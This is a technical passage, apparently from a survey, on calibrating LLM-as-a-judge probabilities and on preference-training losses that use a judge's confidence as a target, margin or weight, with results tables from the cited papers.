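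Ratings on a scale need a more flexible correction than temperature scaling. If a judge puts nearly all its probability on a 3 where most people give a 5, a higher temperature spreads the probability over every rating but never makes 5 the most likely. Dirichlet calibration can make 5 the most likely, because it recalculates each rating's log-probability from a weighted mix of the log-probabilities of all the ratings. In *Human-Residual Steering*, Lyu, Do and Pergola (2026) compared the two methods on 14 sets of human judgements, with Qwen2.5-7B as the judge. They measured the Jensen–Shannon distance between the judge's distribution and the human one, which is 0 for identical distributions and at most 0.83. The average distance was 0.565 before correction, 0.476 after temperature scaling and 0.377 after Dirichlet calibration. For ratings of whether a summary was consistent with its article,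 the three figures were 0.772, 0.622 and 0.209.

### Removing position bias without labels

In pairwise judging, the constant $b$ represents a preference for one position, and a developer can estimate it without any labels. In contextual calibration, the developer gives the judge an input with no content, such as "N/A", and treats any preference it shows as bias. If the judge gives the first position 0.7 and the second 0.3, the developer divides its probabilities on real pairs by those numbers and rescales them to sum to 1. A probability of 0.8 for the first answer then becomes 0.63. Batch calibration estimates the bias from the judge's average probabilities over a batch of real pairs, which assumes that neither position holds better answers on average. If a developer always puts the newer model's answer second, batch calibration will remove part of any real improvement.

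*Judging with Confidence* tested both methods on two small judges. Contextual calibration lowered Qwen-2.5-7B's ECE from 0.210 to 0.189 but raised Gemma-2-9B's from 0.129 to 0.160. Batch calibration changed neither by more than 0.003. These results make sense if most of the error is overconfidence in both directions, because shifting the probabilities towards one position can't fix that. Contextual calibration also assumes that the bias is the same on an empty input as on a real pair. Both methods need the probabilities of a single output token, so they don't suit judges that write out their reasoning first, as *Calibrating LLM Judges* (Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) points out.

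Judging each pair in both orders measures the position bias on that pair but doubles the number of judge calls. Suppose the correct log-odds for answer A are $s$, and the judge adds $b$ to the log-odds of whichever answer comes first. A gets $s+b$ when it comes first and $s-b$ when it comes second, so the average is $s$. With $s = 1$ and $b = 2$, the judge gives A a probability of 0.95 when it comes first and 0.27 when it comes second. Averaging the log-odds gives a probability of 0.73. Averaging the probabilities, as Lee and colleagues did, gives 0.61, which is too close to 0.5 here. Neither average corrects overconfidence that appears in both orders: if the judge gives A 0.99 each time, both averages give 0.99.

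The bias can be large. When Qwen-2.5-7B stated its confidence directly, it chose the same answer in both orders only half the time. Temperature scaling can hide the bias. On Gemma, it moved all the probabilities closer to 0.5, which cut the average mismatch between the two orders from 0.19 to 0.12, but the share of consistent verdicts stayed at 80 percent.

### Combining several judges

Pooling judges can make overconfidence worse. If nine judges each give an answer a probability of 0.70 and a developer adds their log-odds, the combined probability is 0.9995. That would be right if the judges' errors were independent. But Kohli's nine judges were worth only about two independent votes, which would justify 0.84.

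Tian and colleagues propose a method called LLM-as-a-Fuser, in which another model reads each judge's choice, stated confidence and explanation, then gives a verdict and a confidence of its own. The method needs no training, but it requires a call to every judge and one more to the fuser. They tested it on the 350 pairs of JudgeBench:

| Method | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B alone | 77.4% | 11.8 |
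| Majority vote | 80.0% | 10.8 |
| Vote weighted by confidence and entropy | 81.7% | 8.5 |
| Qwen3-235B as fuser | 86.3% | 6.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 as fuser | 68.6% | 21.4 |
| GPT-4o as fuser | 49.7% | 44.1 |

The results depended heavily on the choice of fuser. Qwen3-235B overruled the majority 46 times and was right 34 times, while GPT-4o overruled it 118 times and was right 6 times. DeepSeek-R1 was nearly as accurate as Qwen3-235B when judging alone, so skill as a judge doesn't guarantee skill as a fuser. A developer would need labelled pairs to choose a fuser.

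Even the best fuser seems to have become more accurate without becoming less confident. If it was overconfident at every level, its average confidence was about 93 percent, compared with 89 percent when it judged alone. Its ECE fell because it was right more often, which is an improvement but won't make labels less extreme. Fusing also can't correct a mistake that all the judges share.

### Reading confidence from activations

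A linear probe estimates confidence from the judge's activations, the numbers its layers pass to one another. Radharapu and colleagues had judges reason, state their uncertainty and give a verdict, and recorded the activations at the last token. They then fitted a linear formula that predicts from these activations whether the verdict is right, using the Brier score as the loss and leaving the judge unchanged.

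The probe needs access to the model's weights and thousands of labelled pairs. Radharapu and colleagues drew theirs from a collection with 12,700 pairs that have a known correct answer and 10,200 pairs with human preferences. They compared the probe with the judge's stated confidence and with the vote share over ten runs, which costs about ten times as much. The table gives ECE for two of the judges:

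| Judge and test set | Stated confidence | Ten votes | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B, correctness | 0.131 | 0.202 | 0.025 |
| Llama 70B, human preferences | 0.121 | 0.223 | 0.047 |
| Llama 70B, JudgeBench | 0.145 | 0.224 | 0.077 |
| Llama 70B, RewardBench | 0.045 | 0.041 | 0.067 |
| Qwen 32B, correctness | 0.108 | 0.137 | 0.028 |
| Qwen 32B, human preferences | 0.194 | 0.065 | 0.077 |
| Qwen 32B, JudgeBench | 0.107 | 0.198 | 0.059 |
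| Qwen 32B, RewardBench | 0.027 | 0.035 | 0.106 |

The probes were trained without any pairs from JudgeBench or RewardBench. They generalized well to JudgeBench, which is hard, but their confidence was too low on RewardBench, where judges are usually right. On one fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter judge, the probe's ECE on RewardBench was 0.190, compared with 0.007 for stated confidence. Radharapu and colleagues suggest that stated confidence only looks calibrated on easy pairs because high confidence happens to be correct there. They also consider lower confidence an advantage when mistakes have serious consequences. But the probe was supposed to distinguish easy pairs from hard ones, and on this evidence it does so only partly.

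Lyu and colleagues go further and change the judge's activations. They trained a small component on individual human ratings to calculate a correction for each item. They add this correction at one layer, and the rest of the frozen model turns the result into a distribution over ratings. This reduced the average distance from the human distribution to 0.352, slightly better than the 0.377 from Dirichlet calibration. Unlike temperature scaling, the method also changes which answers score higher, and the correlation between the judge's scores and average human ratings rose from 0.449 to 0.579. Fine-tuning the judge matched the human distributions more closely but required training about 88 times as many parameters.

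### Training the judge on vote shares

In *Beyond Single-Point Judgment*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned judges to reproduce the split of human votes. Their main loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the vote shares and the judge's probabilities, which amounts to cross-entropy with soft labels. They added a small hard-label term to keep training stable. On sentence pairs with five votes each, the divergence of Qwen2.5-7B was 2.08 before training, 0.72 after training on majority labels and 0.31 after training on vote shares. Accuracy was about 93 percent with either kind of training.

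The gain was smaller on MT-Bench, where some pairs have only one vote. The divergence there fell from 3.36 to 0.83 with majority labels and to 0.68 with vote shares. Most of the difference between the two came from a separate technique, which trains the judge against the least favourable vote split close to the observed one. Without it, vote shares gave a divergence of 0.831, compared with 0.833 for majority labels. This is expected, because when a pair has only one vote, its vote share is the same as its majority label. Chen and colleagues note that most datasets have only one annotation per item.

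*Judging with Confidence* offers a way to learn vote shares from single votes. Write $p^*$ for the share of a chosen population that prefers answer B. The judge writes a probability $p$ that B is better, and a vote $y$ is 1 if one member of the population chose B and 0 otherwise. Reinforcement learning then rewards the judge with

$$R = 1-(p-y)^2,$$

which is 1 minus the Brier score for that vote. A reply without a readable probability earns 0.

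This reward is highest, on average, at the true share. The vote is 1 with probability $p^*$ and 0 otherwise, so the expected squared error is

$$p^*(1-p)^2+(1-p^*)\,p^2=(p-p^*)^2+p^*(1-p^*).$$

The last term depends only on how divided the population is, so the judge can't change it. The other term is zero only when $p = p^*$. If 70 percent prefer B, a judge that outputs 0.70 gets an average reward of 0.79, one that outputs 0.95 gets 0.73, and one that outputs 1 gets 0.70. Variation in the judge's output from run to run also lowers the average reward, because the variance adds to the squared error.

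Not every sensible-looking reward has this property. With $1-|p-y|$, a judge facing the same 70–30 split would score 0.58 on average by outputting 0.70 and 0.70 by outputting 1, so training would teach it to be certain. The researchers also tested the logarithm of the probability given to the actual vote, which does peak at the true share, but it gave worse results than the Brier reward on both models. They suspect its heavy penalties for confident mistakes made training unstable.

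The other method in *Judging with Confidence* is supervised fine-tuning, where the judge learns to write the vote share as text. The researchers gave each method a budget of about 50,000 votes, spread over 5,000 pairs with ten votes each for fine-tuning and 50,000 pairs with one vote each for reinforcement learning. They tested the judges on 1,000 new prompts with ten votes each:

| Judge | ECE | Brier score | Squared distance from vote share | Agreement with majority |
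|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, token probabilities | 0.129 | 0.142 | 0.116 | 80.7% |
| with temperature scaling | 0.083 | 0.122 | 0.084 | 80.7% |
| fine-tuned on vote shares | 0.097 | 0.126 | 0.097 | 83.1% |
| trained with Brier reward | 0.088 | 0.095 | 0.076 | 87.1% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, token probabilities | 0.210 | 0.213 | 0.178 | 73.8% |
| with temperature scaling | 0.153 | 0.165 | 0.117 | 74.0% |
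| fine-tuned on vote shares | 0.134 | 0.139 | 0.114 | 82.6% |
| trained with Brier reward | 0.102 | 0.110 | 0.089 | 85.8% |

On Gemma, temperature scaling had a lower ECE than any of the trained judges. The Brier reward gave a much better Brier score, largely because the judge was right more often. On Qwen, the Brier reward did better on every measure.

The ECE and Brier columns use the majority vote as the truth, so the squared distance from the vote share is a fairer test of what the researchers wanted. On that measure, the Brier reward only narrowly beat temperature scaling on Gemma, 0.076 to 0.084. For a developer who only wants less extreme probabilities from a reasonably good judge, temperature scaling provides most of the benefit by fitting a single number. Training mainly adds accuracy and consistency. Qwen's token probabilities favoured the same answer in both orders 65 percent of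 the time, and the Brier reward raised this to 90 percent.

The results also suggest that a labelling budget is better spent on a wider variety of pairs than on a more precise vote share for each. Reinforcement learning on Qwen worked less well with the 5,000 pairs and their ten votes each than with 50,000 pairs and one vote each.

Gemini 2.5 Flash generated all of these votes, each time taking on a randomly chosen persona, such as a safety advocate or someone who likes short answers. One of the seven personas, an everyday user, was four times as likely to be chosen as each of the others. The judges therefore learned to predict the votes of a simulated crowd, and the table can't show whether its vote shares resemble those of real people. There is reason to doubt that they do, since Kamath and colleagues found that personas did little to make models' ratings vary as human ratings do.

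A separate test used human labels from PandaLM, a set of about 1,000 pairs that three experts each judged. Gemma trained with the Brier reward agreed with the experts' majority on 73.2 percent of pairs, compared with 66.5 percent for GPT-4. The researchers give no figure for Gemma before training, so it is unclear how much the training helped. The test also covers only verdicts, not probabilities. A further check came closer to testing calibration, using 900 prompts from Chatbot Arena, where the public votes on anonymous answers. People preferred the older of two Gemma versions 43 percent of the time, and the best estimate of that rate from a trained Qwen judge was 7 points off. But an average over 900 pairs can be nearly right even when many individual probabilities are wrong.

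### Judges that abstain

A judge can also decline to give a verdict when it is unsure. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, keep a verdict only if the judge's confidence reaches a threshold λ. They choose λ so that

$$P(\text{verdict matches human majority}\mid \text{confidence}\ge\lambda)\;\ge\;1-\alpha$$

holds with probability at least $1-\delta$. The developer sets α, the tolerated rate of disagreement, and δ, the risk that the guarantee fails.

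Finding the threshold takes about 500 human-labelled pairs. The procedure starts with a threshold near 1, counts the disagreements among the pairs above it, and uses the binomial distribution to calculate an upper bound on the true disagreement rate. It keeps lowering the threshold as long as the bound stays within α. With α and δ both at 0.1, a threshold with 5 disagreements among 100 pairs passes, because a true rate of 10 percent would produce 5 or fewer only 6 percent of the time. A threshold with 6 disagreements fails, because the same rate would produce 6 or fewer 12 percent of the time.

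The guarantee doesn't require calibrated confidence, but poor confidence scores make the judge abstain more often. Jung and colleagues therefore introduced Simulated Annotators, a method that prompts the judge five times, each time with five example choices from a different human annotator, and averages the probabilities. This cut GPT-4-turbo's ECE from 0.217 to 0.095 on AlpacaEval, a set of chatbot answers, and from 0.196 to 0.039 on Reddit summaries.

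The simulation may matter less than the name suggests. When the researchers replaced the annotators' choices with random ones, ECE was still only 0.113 on AlpacaEval and 0.079 on the summaries. Most of the improvement seems to come from varying the prompt and averaging the results.

Jung and colleagues also arranged judges in a cascade. Mistral-7B judges first, low-confidence cases go to GPT-3.5, and those still below the confidence threshold go to GPT-4-turbo. On Chatbot Arena, GPT-4-turbo alone agreed with people on 78 percent of pairs. With a target of 85 percent agreement, the cascade kept 63 percent of pairs and met the target in 91 percent of 1,000 random splits of the data. Keeping every GPT-4-turbo verdict with at least 0.85 confidence retained 95 percent of pairs but met the target in only 0.1 percent of splits. With five simulated annotators, the cascade cost 2.8 times as much as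 one GPT-4-turbo call per pair. With one simulated annotator, it kept nearly as many pairs and cost about a third less than a single call.

The cascade tended to abstain on pairs where people disagreed more. On average, 90 percent of annotators sided with the majority on the pairs it kept, compared with 82 percent on the pairs it left out. Discarding those pairs removes some of the disagreement from the training data, as the standard release of HelpSteer2 does. The guarantee also applies only to the average over the pairs it kept and gives no probability for any single label, so the developer still has to decide whether a verdict on one of them should count as 0.85, 0.95 or 1.

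Jin, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement*, question the assumption that agreement with people rises steadily with the judge's confidence, because they found cases where it doesn't, including with Simulated Annotators. They instead use a small neural network to combine the judge's probabilities under many different sets of example choices into one confidence score. They train it on pairs of cases, one where the judge agreed with people and one where it didn't, and penalise the network unless it scores the agreement higher by some margin. A wider margin separates the cases more clearly but is harder to achieve on noisy data, so training also adjusts the margin.

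They set a target of 85 percent agreement and a 10 percent risk of failure. The table shows how often a cascade of three open models met the target over 1,000 splits, with the share of pairs it kept in brackets:

| Dataset | Simulated Annotators | Learned ranking |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 90.8% (34%) | 94.8% (38%) |
| Chatbot Arena | 90.2% (52%) | 92.7% (56%) |
| Reddit summaries | 73.6% (46%) | 79.2% (48%) |
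| HH-RLHF | 46.9% (31%) | 51.6% (37%) |

The learned ranking was better everywhere, but it needed about 3,000 extra training examples per dataset. On HH-RLHF, Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, both methods missed the target about half the time. A poor confidence ranking probably doesn't fully explain this, because the procedure stops at the first threshold that fails, so a bad ranking should mainly reduce the number of pairs it keeps. Chance variation in the test sets or the way the cascade combines its thresholds may explain some of the shortfall. A developer should check the agreement rate on fresh human labels before relying on the guarantee.

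### Moving a correction to another task

Most of these methods need labels from the task at hand, and a developer may hope to reuse a correction from elsewhere. Afrin and Shihab audited this in September 2026 by moving corrections between eight domains, including mathematics, code and summarisation. They used 13 judges and 1,176 transfers in all. The main set had 448 transfers with eight small judges, whose average Brier score was 0.414 before correction:

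| Correction | Average change in Brier score | Transfers it made worse |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature from one other domain | −0.147 | 13% |
| Platt scaling from one other domain | −0.052 | 34% |
| Temperature from all other domains | −0.163 | 17% |
| Temperature from 16 labels in the new domain | −0.171 | 9% |
| Platt scaling from 16 labels in the new domain | −0.136 | 12% |

Temperature scaling transfers to new domains better than Platt scaling, probably because it only moves probabilities towards or away from 0.5. Platt scaling also adds a constant that reflects how often answers were correct in the old domain. If 90 percent were correct there and only 30 percent are correct in the new one, the constant pushes probabilities in the wrong direction.

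Even with the best correction, the judges' average Brier score was about 0.243, barely better than the 0.25 they would get by always answering 0.5. Calibration mostly reduced these judges' unwarranted confidence.

Platt scaling fitted on another domain can do more harm to better judges. It worsened results in 55 percent of transfers for four newer judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters. It also raised the average Brier score of Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 0.052 (lower is better), while Platt scaling with 16 labels from the new domain lowered it by the same amount. The Claude result comes from only one model and 56 transfers.

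A developer can't detect a bad transfer without labels from the new domain. Suppose a judge gives every answer there the same score. Without labels, the developer can't tell whether a quarter or three quarters of the answers are correct, and the corrected probability will be at least 0.25 off in one of those cases. Afrin and Shihab also tested whether the difference in accuracy between two domains predicts a bad transfer. The correlation was 0.25, with a confidence interval that included zero, and it fell to 0.09 when another model wrote the answers. They recommend using any available labels to fit a new temperature.

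The audit had only 40 items per domain, and models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters wrote all the answers. The judges rated whether single answers were correct, so the figures may not hold for pairwise preferences. Jung and colleagues had more encouraging results with preferences. When they set thresholds using answers from one group of models and tested them on another group's answers, the cascade still met its target more than 90 percent of the time.

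RLAIF involves a similar transfer even when the task stays the same, because the policy's answers change during training. Agnihotri and Kapoor's token-probability judge, for example, underestimated the policy's accuracy even though they had calibrated it beforehand. Labelling a few dozen of the policy's newer answers from time to time would show whether the original correction still fits.

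## Training objectives that use margins and confidence

Suppose an AI judge gives answer A a 95 percent chance of being better than answer B, while only 60 percent of people would prefer A. How much this pair changes the policy depends on how the loss uses the 0.95. It can serve as a target probability for the model to match, set the margin by which A should outscore B, or determine the pair's weight. Some methods ignore the number and use the policy itself to estimate how much to trust each label.

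As before, $q$ is the judge's probability that A is better. Let $h$ be the reward margin that the model in training currently gives A over B, and let $P = \sigma(h)$ be the matching probability. Each training step changes $h$ in proportion to the negative slope of the loss, called the push here. With a hard label favoring A, the push is $1-P$. It falls to 0.05 at a margin of 2.94 but never reaches zero, so training keeps increasing the margin.

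### The judge's number as a target

The most direct approach is to train DPO with the cross-entropy loss that reward models use with soft labels. The push on the margin is then $q-P$, which reaches zero when $P$ equals $q$. The margin therefore stops at 2.94 if the label is the judge's 0.95, and would stop at 0.41 if it were the human share of 0.6 or a label clamped to 0.6, as in Constitutional AI. This loss passes on all of the judge's overconfidence but doesn't add to it.

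The original version of conservative DPO, which Eric Mitchell proposed in 2023, ignores the judge's confidence and uses the same target for every pair. The developer assumes that a share ε of the labels is wrong and replaces each target of 1 with 1 − ε, which is known as label smoothing. With ε at 0.1, every margin stops growing at 2.20, whether the judge's confidence was 0.55 or 0.99.

Robust DPO (rDPO) starts from the same assumption and does the opposite. Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, write its loss as

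$$L = -\frac{1-\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}\log\sigma(h) + \frac{\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}\log\sigma(-h).$$

The push equals $(1-\varepsilon)/(1-2\varepsilon) - P$. With ε at 0.1, the target is 1.125, and since no probability can exceed 1, the push never drops below 0.125. The loss is meant to restore a real preference that random mistakes have diluted. That makes sense for careless annotators, but an AI judge that repeats the same verdict every time has little random error to undo, so the correction just makes its labels more extreme.

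*Margin Matching Preference Optimization* (Kim, Seo and colleagues, 2024) sets a separate target for each pair of answers, based on the gap $m$ between their ratings. The target is $\sigma(\gamma m)$, and training stops widening the margin at $\gamma m$. With γ at 0.5, ratings of 8 and 5 give a target of 0.82 and a stopping point of 1.5. The constant γ acts as an inverse temperature, so a small enough value could offset a judge's overconfidence. But Kim and colleagues chose γ by validation accuracy, which depends on how often the model ranks two answers correctly and is a poor measure of whether its probabilities are too extreme.

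They trained Gemma-7B on GPT-4's ratings from UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 64,000 prompts with answers from many models, and separately on Reddit replies scored by users' votes. GPT-4 then graded the trained models from 1 to 10 on MT-Bench:

| Training | GPT-4 ratings | Reddit votes |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning only | 6.84 | 6.84 |
| DPO | 7.40 | 6.49 |
| DPO with label smoothing, 0.1 or 0.2 | 7.12 | – |
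| Margin matching | 7.53 | 7.23 |

Margin matching gained only 0.13 over DPO when GPT-4 supplied both the labels and the grades. It gained 0.74 with the human votes, where ordinary DPO made the model worse than before. Many of those votes were close, and DPO treated narrow leads the same as wide ones. Smoothing every label by the same amount lowered the score, so the benefit seems to come from giving different pairs different targets.

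Finite targets also helped when training ran longer. In a third pass over the GPT-4 ratings, DPO's margins on held-out pairs rose sharply and its MT-Bench score fell. With margin matching, the margins stayed moderate and the score improved. The margin-matched model also had a much lower ECE on a collection of older preference datasets that includes human comparisons. So targets from an AI judge can produce better-calibrated preferences than hard labels, even when nobody has calibrated the judge.

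*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) reports a less favourable result for soft targets. It proposes a loss called GDPO, which replaces each answer's probability with a weighted geometric average of both answers' probabilities. The algebra reduces to

$$L = -\log\sigma\big((2q-1)\,h\big).$$

Under GDPO, a pair with $q$ at 0.5 has no effect, whereas a soft target of 0.5 would pull the two rewards together. At a margin of zero, GDPO and the soft target push equally hard, by $q - 0.5$. They differ at larger margins because GDPO keeps widening the margin without a stopping point. The small multiplier inside the sigmoid makes the push on contested pairs fade slowly. At a margin of 2.94, the push on a pair with a label of 0.6 is 0.071, compared with 0.050 under a hard label. GDPO therefore slows the growth of margins on contested pairs early in training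 but doesn't limit their eventual size.

The researchers used PaLM 2-L as the judge and the smaller PaLM 2-XS as the policy. On the usual preference datasets, most of the judge's probabilities fell between 0.95 and 1, so they built new pairs with closer answers to get a wider spread. PaLM 2-L also did the grading. The table shows how often it preferred the trained policy's answer to GPT-4's:

| Task | DPO | DPO with soft targets | GDPO |
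|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday plans | 66.2% | 35.7% | 72.4% |
| Helpfulness | 16.2% | 16.1% | 19.8% |
| Harmlessness | 41.0% | 39.5% | 43.3% |
| Summaries | 4.0% | 3.8% | 4.7% |

On the everyday plans, soft targets gave the best average accuracy at predicting the judge's preferences but by far the worst plans. The researchers explain this with a toy problem in which some low-reward actions are especially common in the training data. A policy that fits the preferences accurately still favours those actions, because accurate rewards are too small to overcome the starting model's tendency to choose them. The researchers also had the policies always write the most likely next token, so a modest shift in probabilities often didn't change the output. Exaggerated margins therefore helped. But PaLM 2-L was both judge and grader, so a policy that exaggerated PaLM 2-L's preferences would score well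 whether or not people shared them.

A target can also avoid log-odds altogether. IPO, the finite-target loss from Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues, uses a squared error, and its soft-label version amounts to

$$L \propto \big(h - (q - \tfrac12)\big)^2.$$

IPO's target margin is 0.45 for the judge's label of 0.95 and 0.10 for the human label of 0.6, and no label can raise it above 0.5. With β at 0.1, fitting the 0.95 label exactly multiplies the odds of A over B by 90 in IPO, compared with about six trillion in DPO with a soft target. Results are mixed on whether limiting the margin this way lowers quality. In the PaLM experiments, IPO beat DPO on helpfulness, harmlessness and summaries but did worse on everyday plans. In Kim and colleagues' test on GPT-4 ratings, IPO scored 6.50 and DPO scored 7.40.

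### The number as a required margin

When Meta trained the reward models for Llama 2 in 2023, its annotators had marked how much better the preferred answer was. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, give the loss as

$$L = -\log\sigma(h - m),$$

where one setting of $m$ was 3 for "significantly better", 2 for "better", 1 for "slightly better" and 0 for "negligibly better". The loss does not stop once the margin reaches $m$. It moves the whole hard-label curve $m$ units to the right, so the push at a margin of $m$ is still 0.5.

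If a developer sets $m$ to the judge's log-odds, 2.94, the gradient at a margin of 2.94 is ten times as large as with a plain hard label, and it falls to 0.05 only at a margin of 5.89. Conflicting labels don't offer much protection either. When labels on similar pairs split 60–40, the loss with ordinary hard labels is lowest at a margin of 0.41. If each label also requires a margin of 2.94, the loss is lowest at a margin of about 2.27.

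Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, avoid numerical scores. They show an annotator two preferences, A over B and C over D, and ask which is stronger. If A over B is stronger, the loss is

$$L = -\log\sigma\big(h_{AB} - \mathrm{clip}(\tilde h_{CD})\big).$$

Here $\tilde h_{CD}$ is the margin that a slowly updated copy of the policy gives the weaker pair. Training treats it as a constant, since the policy could otherwise lower the loss by reversing the weaker preference. The clipping keeps it between zero and a fixed maximum, because the loss could explode without a limit.

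The judge's overconfidence doesn't affect this method if the judge inflates all its probabilities but keeps them in the same order, because the comparisons of which preference is stronger stay the same. The 0.95 on the contested example pair does harm only if the judge gives lower probabilities to pairs on which people agree.

Chittepu and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B on UltraFeedback, where AI-assigned scores determined which preference was stronger. They also ran a smaller test on 5,000 pairs with GPT-4.1 making the comparisons. In both, they measured how often UltraRM, a reward model trained on UltraFeedback, preferred the result to ordinary DPO's. They also report length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, where an AI judge compares answers with those of a reference model:

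| Loss | UltraRM, full data | AlpacaEval 2, full data | UltraRM, 5,000 pairs | AlpacaEval 2, 5,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | – | 11.7% | – | 7.7% |
| Margin of 1 for every pair | 54.9% | 11.7% | 53.1% | 8.4% |
| Score gap as margin | 61.3% | 12.4% | 56.9% | 10.4% |
| Score gap as weight | 53.7% | 11.0% | 50.7% | 8.1% |
| Preferences over preferences | 62.4% | 14.2% | 62.2% | 11.1% |

Comparing preferences worked at least as well as using the scores directly, even though it discards most of their detail. The lead was small on the full data by UltraRM's measure and larger on the 5,000 pairs. AI systems supplied both the labels and the grades, though a second, independent reward model ranked the methods in the same order on the full data. A version that paired every preference with weaker ones predicted UltraFeedback's labels with 80 percent accuracy, about nine points more than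 the version in the table, but wrote worse answers. Its accuracy rose slightly when the researchers made the strength labels uninformative, so the nine-point gain probably came from how they chose which preferences to compare.

A required margin can also come from the policy, without any number from the judge. In *AMaPO*, Deng, Feng and Lei (2025) compare each pair's current margin with the mean μ and standard deviation $s$ of the margins in its training batch:

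$$\gamma = \max\!\left(\frac{\mu-h}{s}\,\mu,\;0\right), \qquad m = \begin{cases} \beta e^{\gamma} & \text{if } \gamma>0\\ 0 & \text{if } \gamma=0.\end{cases}$$

Here $h$ uses the policy's own log-probabilities, averaged over each answer's length. Once the average margin is positive, pairs above the average have no required margin, and pairs below it have a required margin that grows with the shortfall. On Llama-3-8B, this method had a length-controlled win rate of 26.4 percent on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 22.0 percent for SimPO, a DPO variant that requires the same margin for every pair. The gain was only 1.4 points when training started from the instruction-tuned Llama. In these tests, GPT-4 or a reward model provided the labels, and an AI judge graded the results.

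AMaPO puts the most weight on pairs where the policy contradicts the label. The policy has the most to learn from these pairs if it is wrong, but if the judge is wrong, the extra weight trains the policy to repeat the judge's mistakes.

### The number as a weight

Chittepu and colleagues' "score gap as weight" is the scaled Bradley–Terry loss, which the HelpSteer2 researchers introduced for reward models:

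$$L = -\,m\log\sigma(h).$$

They set $m$ to 3, 2 or 1 according to how strongly the annotators preferred the answer. Training treats a pair with a weight of 3 as if it appeared three times. It still pushes the margin for a single pair up without limit, but a weight has a milder effect than a required margin when labels conflict. If similar pairs split 60–40 and all have the same weight, the weights cancel and the margin settles at 0.41.

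Afzali and colleagues weight each pair by $2q-1$, where $q$ is its label, so the weight rises from zero at a label of 0.5 to one at a label of 1. The judge's label of 0.95 gives the example pair a weight of 0.9, while the human share of 0.6 would give it 0.2. The judge's overconfidence makes the pair count 4.5 times as much as it should.

Their annotators were small models, with 125 million or 500 million parameters, trained on human labels. In the main set-up, they trained the annotator on 30 percent of the human-labelled pairs, then used it to label the rest for a larger policy. Keeping only the 30 percent of pairs on which the annotator was most confident gave a better policy than using all its labels, or than using human labels on the same pairs. That result led them to the weighted loss, which needed only 20 percent of the human labels to beat ordinary DPO trained on all of them. A reward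 model graded the policies, and each result comes from a single run.

Unlike a prompted judge, these annotators learned their probabilities from human choices with a Bradley–Terry loss, as Anthropic's well-calibrated reward model did. Afzali and colleagues call the resulting weight "well-calibrated", but their only justification is that it lies between 0 and 1, which is also true of any overconfident judge's weight.

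Rho (2025), in *Margin Adaptive DPO*, takes nearly the opposite view of which pairs deserve attention. Rho trains a reward model on the preference data, takes its margin $R$ for each pair, and weights the DPO loss by

$$w = \frac{\sigma(cR)}{\sigma(R)}.$$

The factor $c$ is above 1 for margins smaller than a threshold and below 1 for larger ones, which is meant to amplify subtle preferences and damp obvious ones. If $c$ is 4 and the reward model gives A a probability of 0.6, matching the human split, a label for A gets a weight of 1.39 and a label for B gets 0.41. Across many such labels, the policy's target becomes 84–16 instead of 60–40.

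The damping is much weaker. When an obvious pair is labelled as the reward model expects, its weight cannot fall below 0.5, because the sigmoid of a positive number is at least 0.5. A label that strongly contradicts the reward model keeps its full weight of 1, because Rho found that applying the formula to such labels would make training unstable. Whether a pair counts as obvious also depends on the threshold. Rho used a threshold of 7 in one test, which makes a margin of 2.94 subtle, so the method would strengthen the judge's 0.95 instead of damping it.

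Rho tested the method on human preferences between summaries of Reddit posts, with an AI judge comparing outputs in both orders. The method's net win rate (wins minus losses, as a share of comparisons) was 31 to 35 percent against DPO and 2 to 11 percent against β-DPO, which adjusts β for each batch of pairs. Nearly all the benefit came from amplification. Against the model before preference training, ordinary DPO had a net win rate of 42 to 45 percent, damping alone 48 to 52 percent, and amplification alone 80 to 83 percent. Adding damping to amplification helped by about 5 points when the policy always chose its most likely token, and made no clear difference otherwise.

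Afzali and colleagues improved results by giving close pairs less weight, while Rho did so by giving them more. The source of the labels may explain the difference. When a very small annotator model gives two answers similar scores, it may be unable to tell them apart, whereas a person who chooses between two similar summaries may have noticed a real difference. An overconfident judge would cause both methods to weight pairs wrongly, because its scores would make close pairs look far apart.

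A developer can also vary β instead of the weight. *SP^2DPO* (2026) gives each pair its own β, based on the size of the gap that a panel of AI annotators reports between the two answers.

### Targets, margins and weights compared on human ratings

Afsharrad and colleagues compared soft targets, required margins and weights on the same human ratings from HelpSteer2 and its successor, HelpSteer3. They trained reward models from three base models and tested them on RewardBench, which is graded without an AI judge. Averaged over the six combinations of base model and dataset, weights scored 76.8 percent, required margins 75.4 and soft targets 73.8. Each method beat the other two in at least one combination, so none was reliably best. The soft targets were guesses, from 0.65 for the weakest preference to 0.95 for the strongest, so their low average doesn't mean that well-chosen targets would do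 badly.

All three losses need someone to decide what "significantly better" is worth. Afsharrad and colleagues let the data decide, with a standard statistical method called ordinal regression. The model learns a series of thresholds along with its rewards. If the category "better" lies between thresholds $a$ and $b$, its probability is

$$P(\text{better}) = \sigma(b-h) - \sigma(a-h),$$

which is highest when $h$ is halfway between them. Every category except the two at the ends therefore has a finite stopping point. The strongest preference has no upper threshold, so a judge that calls everything "significantly better" still pushes margins up without limit.

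The version with symmetric thresholds averaged 78.5 percent on RewardBench. In one comparison, it made 282 errors and an ordinary reward model made 433. Its average margin on those errors was 0.50, compared with 3.83 for the ordinary model. Some of that difference may come from a smaller reward scale overall, because the method penalises large thresholds. The researchers also trained for eight passes over the data, which gives the ordinary model's margins plenty of time to grow.

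### Reliability inferred during training

Other methods use only the judge's choice and let the policy assess it. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, give each annotator a reliability η, the share of that annotator's labels that are correct. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a particular label is correct is

$$w = \frac{P\,\eta}{P\,\eta + (1-P)(1-\eta)}.$$

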